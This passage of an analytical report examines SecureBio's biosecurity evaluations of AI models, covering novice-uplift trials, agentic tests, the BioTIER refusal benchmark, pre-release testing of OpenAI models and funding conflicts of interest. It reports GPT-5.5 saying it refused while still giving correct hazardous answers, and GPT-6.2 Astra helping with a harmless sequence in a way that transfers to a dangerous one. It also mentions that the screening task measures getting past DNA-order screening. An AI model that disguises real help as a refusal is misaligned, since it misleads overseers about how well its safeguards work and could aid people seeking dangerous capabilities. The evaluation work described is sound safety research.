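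Novices showed no clear uplift from models on one long virology design task, scoring 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. The researchers suspect that giving both groups the key scientific paper removed most of the models' advantage. If so, much of a model's help on such tasks comes from finding and explaining the right literature.

The second study took place in a laboratory and had no authors from SecureBio. Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models. The novices had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks from a multi-step virology procedure, with no human guidance. The researchers chose the models, which included o3, partly for their VCT scores.

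Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show that models helped or hindered. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Of those with access to models, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, although more than two-thirds of the VCT's questions depend on images.

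So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the result doesn't show that the models were useless. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably gave novices modest help in the laboratory, and almost certainly far less than the fivefold gain that Zhang and colleagues measured on the VCT. Newer models may help more, but the trial can't show how much.

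Seth Donoughe, who was then SecureBio's director of AI and has since moved to RAND, has responded to a broader version of the objection. Some sceptics believe that AI can never match an experienced biologist because so much of a biologist's knowledge is tacit, held in intuition and manual skill. Donoughe replies that how much expertise is truly tacit is an empirical question. He writes that scientists in SecureBio's studies have generally overestimated their own abilities, how much they agree with one another, and how hard it is to put their knowledge into words.

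The VCT results support his first two points, since specialists did badly on questions from their own fields and often disagreed with the consensus answer. But if experts agree less than they think, an answer key based on their agreement is also less reliable. His argument is strongest for the intellectual side of a scientist's work. The novices in the Active Site trial also had to carry out the procedures themselves, for which they found videos more useful than any single model.

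## Assessments of new models before release, and who pays for them

SecureBio also uses its question tests in pre-release assessments, at a stage when the developer can still change the model.

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI switched off its filters, separate programs that block requests they classify as biologically hazardous, but the model still had the refusals OpenAI had trained into it. For later models, OpenAI also supplied a version without trained refusals, which SecureBio calls "railfree". A railfree version shows roughly what people could get from a model if they defeated all its safeguards.

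SecureBio tests new models before release, first with questions and then with agentic tests, in which the model uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task. Its specialists also question the model at length. Three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours in conversation with GPT-5.5.

### The agentic tests

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes three tasks that correspond to steps towards obtaining a dangerous DNA sequence: designing DNA fragments, getting past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders, and writing code for a laboratory robot.

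The experts recruited for the baseline had a PhD in biology or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of programming experience. They had up to five hours for each task and averaged 33%, 22% and 20%. Ben Mueller, in his addition to Donoughe's farewell post, puts their overall average at 24%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94%, 78% and 100%, and all the models beat the median expert on the tasks they did not refuse.

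Beating the median expert was easier than it sounds. Twelve experts attempted the fragment task, and the published average, margin of error and percentiles are all consistent with one expert getting everything right, four scoring 75%, and seven scoring zero, which would make the median score zero. Most of these biologists probably knew something about designing DNA fragments but struggled with the programming. Liu and colleagues found coding errors in several submissions, and note that a biologist would normally use a dedicated design program or work by hand. ABC-Bench is therefore good evidence that agents can do these tasks, but much weaker evidence of how far ahead of biologists they are.

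Liu and colleagues also tested one task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote code for a robot to perform a DNA procedure with a harmless commercial kit. A person gave the model the manufacturer's instructions and photographs of the robot, and passed back the error messages when the code failed to run. All three attempts produced the right DNA. The robot supplied some of the manual skill that novices lacked in the Active Site trial, but a person still had to prepare the materials. Many laboratories also perform this procedure every week.

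SecureBio's other main agentic test, ABLE, concerns specialised biological AI tools. Its nine tasks follow a dual-use protein-design project from the first plan to the choice of the best candidates. SecureBio has expert scores for only three of them. It keeps ABLE for independent assessments and doesn't license it openly.

### GPT-5.5 and the refusals that helped

SecureBio's most worrying finding about GPT-5.5 in these agentic tests was that the model often said it couldn't help, offered a safer alternative, and then included correct answers to the original request in that alternative. On ABLE's planning task, it said in every run that it was refusing, but in many runs it still met many of the scoring criteria. On ABC-Bench's screening task, it refused wholly or partly in 23% of cases, but usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway. Counting only refusals would have overstated how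 well the safeguards worked.

Refusals also make capability scores harder to interpret, as they did for Opus 4 on the human pathogen test. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 of the other 60 right. Its score is 36% if the evaluator counts refusals as failures and 60% if the evaluator leaves them out. Its real ability could be anywhere from 36% to 76%, depending on how many of the refused questions it could have answered. Refusals that contain useful answers add to the problem, because they earn points in the first score but are left out of the second. On several ABLE tasks, GPT-5.5's raw score was higher than the share of runs it didn't refuse.

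In conversation with the model, the specialists found its scientific reasoning strong. When one specialist described a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched those in a real, unpublished study. It also misread a paper and defended the mistake until the specialist pointed it out. The model tended to discuss concepts and withhold practical detail. SecureBio thought this would make it less useful to novices, but that it might still help experts plan. The model sometimes refused less firmly when a specialist presented the request as benign. SecureBio did not systematically test how well the safeguards would withstand a determined user.

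### BioTIER and GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio built a separate test, BioTIER, to measure refusals directly. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts by hand (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026, *BioTIER*). Of these, 249 concern catastrophic harm, and SecureBio thinks models should refuse them for almost everyone. Another 149 concern dual-use research, and SecureBio would have models answer them for verified researchers but not for the general public. Models should always answer the remaining 144, which are harmless, although some come close to dangerous subjects. Three smaller AI models decide by majority vote whether each response is a refusal.

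The 52 models tested refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the risky prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, but it also refused almost a quarter of the harmless prompts. Among open-weight models, the highest refusal rate for risky prompts was 47.1%. On one theme, which Marshall and colleagues do not name, most models answered every prompt.

A developer can make a model more cautious without making it much less useful. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, it refused 73.5% of risky prompts, up from 45.5%, and its answers to harmless ones had hardly changed. But SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* points out that strong safeguards on one model offer little practical security if a capable and permissive open-weight model is freely available.

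BioTIER measures whether a model refuses to answer, and a response can count as an answer even if its content is wrong. The test uses single questions in English and doesn't try to trick the models. Its scores therefore don't directly measure uplift. The AI developer Reflection, which ran BioTIER on its own model, adds in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that a high refusal rate doesn't show how much refusals hinder people with legitimate questions.

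SecureBio ran BioTIER on GPT-5.6 Sol after the model's limited release in June 2026. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models, and answered 99% of safe ones.

BioTIER's refusal score combines catastrophic and dual-use prompts, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 66% doesn't necessarily indicate a weakness. A model that refused all 249 catastrophic prompts and answered all 149 dual-use prompts would score 63%, and SecureBio recommends exactly this behaviour for verified researchers. Separate scores for the two groups would show whether GPT-5.6 Sol answered mainly dual-use prompts or many catastrophic ones too.

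The railfree version set a new record on the screening task, though SecureBio judged that the approach it found would be inconvenient in practice. The version intended for release refused the task outright. Testing both versions let SecureBio measure the model's ability separately from its refusals.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, SecureBio tested a version of it with filters off. That version refused every request on a more advanced screening test, while the railfree version scored 72.8%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes these figures for comparison. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was much harder to trick into harmful answers than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI had trained it to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. The overview credits internal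 and external testing but doesn't mention SecureBio.

The link between a finding and a change is much clearer for GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio got access on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. With filters off, the model had refused only 2.1% of requests on the advanced screening test. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and helped with that instead, but a user could have applied the same help to the dangerous sequence. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every request. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

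The versions with OpenAI's normal filters had blocked the task all along, so ordinary users would probably not have received this help. The repair restored a second layer of protection, which matters if someone gets past the filters or OpenAI switches them off for a trusted customer. This episode is the best evidence that SecureBio's assessments change models, though the account is SecureBio's own. The retest used the same task, so the perfect result could reflect a fix limited to that task.

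OpenAI has described its response only in general terms, writing in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that findings from outside testers "help validate and inform our approach". Besides SecureBio, these testers include Sequitur Research. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes Sequitur's simulated laboratory test, which OpenAI included in its safety report on the model.

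Safeguards also change after a model's release, which makes a pre-release assessment out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of BioTIER's harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing nearly all the risky ones. Anthropic wrote in a model card that month that it had "continued to reduce false positives", but there is no sign that it did so because of BioTIER. Grok 4.7's refusal rate for risky prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month.

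SecureBio now publishes such results on a public dashboard. This is probably the dashboard that Open Philanthropy paid for in March 2025.

### Government contracts

Governments have also begun to buy SecureBio's expertise. SecureBio contracted first with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and on 3 February 2026 it announced a contract with the European Commission's AI Office. The European contract is meant to support the European Union's AI Act (SecureBio, 2026).

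SecureBio's part of the European work lasts three years. It will adapt existing tests such as the VCT to the Commission's system, write new ones to fill gaps, check their quality against human experts, and build the software to run them. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, leads the consortium. The other members include the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose policy paper provoked the 2023 dispute over SecureBio's early evidence.

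These contracts give SecureBio customers that don't sell AI models. They also mean a regulator will rely on tests from an organisation that takes money from the regulated companies.

### The OpenAI Foundation's grant

In August 2026 SecureBio announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation for its Detection division. The grant is nearly twice the total of Open Philanthropy's six published grants to SecureBio. The foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI's for-profit company, and the foundation and the company have almost identical boards.

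Jeff Kaufman, who led the early-warning project that Open Philanthropy funded in 2023, openly described the conflict of interest when SecureBio announced the grant. He had begun talks in May 2025 with a member of OpenAI's national security policy staff, who later moved to the foundation. He worried, among other things, that SecureBio AI might soften its criticism of OpenAI so that the foundation would give Detection more money later.

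Kaufman's main evidence against this was the GPT-5.5 assessment. In April the grant was at its most sensitive stage, and the leaders of the AI team knew about it. They still published the finding that some of the model's refusals gave dangerous help. This is good evidence that the prospect of money didn't suppress a damaging result. It is weaker evidence about the danger Kaufman considered more realistic, that assessments would gradually become more generous without anyone asking for it, because a single report can't reveal a gradual change.

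SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* states that the AI team has separate leadership, budgets and deliverables from Detection, and that SecureBio may spend the grant only on Detection. But both teams are under Mueller, SecureBio's executive director, whom Donoughe describes as closely involved in the AI team's technical and strategic decisions.

Kaufman thought that developers' payments for assessments created a closer tie than the grant, because there was no division between teams to separate the money from the work. OpenAI had covered the costs of the GPT-5.5 assessment, which is a common arrangement. He saw a similar problem in donations from Anthropic employees, since SecureBio also evaluates Anthropic's models. One critic replied that disclosing the dependence did not remove it, and that OpenAI could show real respect for independence by giving evaluators several years' funding.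 That would remove the pressure to win the next contract, but the evaluators would still have to think about renewal.

Kaufman also worried that better detection might make developers less careful, or that OpenAI might use the grant to deflect criticism. He thought the first effect was real but small, because developers have legal and reputational reasons to keep their safeguards. The second worried him more, and he asked people to keep pressing OpenAI and other developers to slow down and reduce the risk.

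### Rules on conflicts of interest

According to its published principles, SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment, accepts nothing from others, and promises to disclose which companies pay. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. Developers see a report before publication so that they can identify confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also keeps some test questions to itself, which helps it notice if a developer has trained a model to do well on the others.

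These protections are substantial against a developer that tries to interfere but weaker against self-censorship by the evaluator, partly because SecureBio's commitment to publish its own report applies only where it considers disclosure appropriate. It could keep an awkward assessment private without breaking its rules, though it would need a defensible reason.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has a stricter rule on grants. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out miscellaneous grants and investments from organisations whose models Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. Apollo asks those organisations to pay a fair market price for the work, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluations.

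A grant from OpenAI would break Apollo's rule. The OpenAI Foundation is formally separate, so a literal reading might permit its grant, but the shared board and the ownership stake create the conflict the rule is meant to prevent. SecureBio's case for taking the money is that an early-warning system could save many lives and few donors would pay $17.2 million for one. Apollo has no comparable project to give up. Its rule also allows ordinary contract payments, and an evaluator that depends on contracts has a strong reason to keep its customers happy.

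### What philanthropic money can change

Coefficient Giving has helped fund at least one of these tests, BioTIER. Marshall and colleagues list it among the funders, alongside the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and several AI firms. They report that the funders had no part in the prompts, methods or analysis, but they don't give the amounts. Liu and colleagues thank Sentinel Bio, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and some unnamed organisations for funding ABC-Bench. They don't name Coefficient Giving.

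Philanthropy is most useful for work that no single developer has much reason to pay for. A company gains little from a public ranking that puts its model below a rival's, or from regular checks on whether its safeguards have weakened since release. No single developer has much reason to fund better human baselines either, though the ABC-Bench results show they are badly needed. With enough philanthropic funding, SecureBio could also decline payment for its assessments, or stop working with a developer that demanded too much control.

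A grantmaker worried about engineered pandemics may welcome alarming results, as critics suggested in 2023, while a developer about to launch a product would usually prefer reassuring ones. Taking money from both gives SecureBio some protection from their influence, but only if it could afford to lose either funder.

Donors also can't buy access to unreleased models. OpenAI chose which versions of GPT-5.5 SecureBio would see and gave it eight days with the model. SecureBio promises to say publicly when its access was inadequate, which may embarrass a developer into offering more. Only a law could require a developer to grant access, or to delay a release because of what an assessor found.
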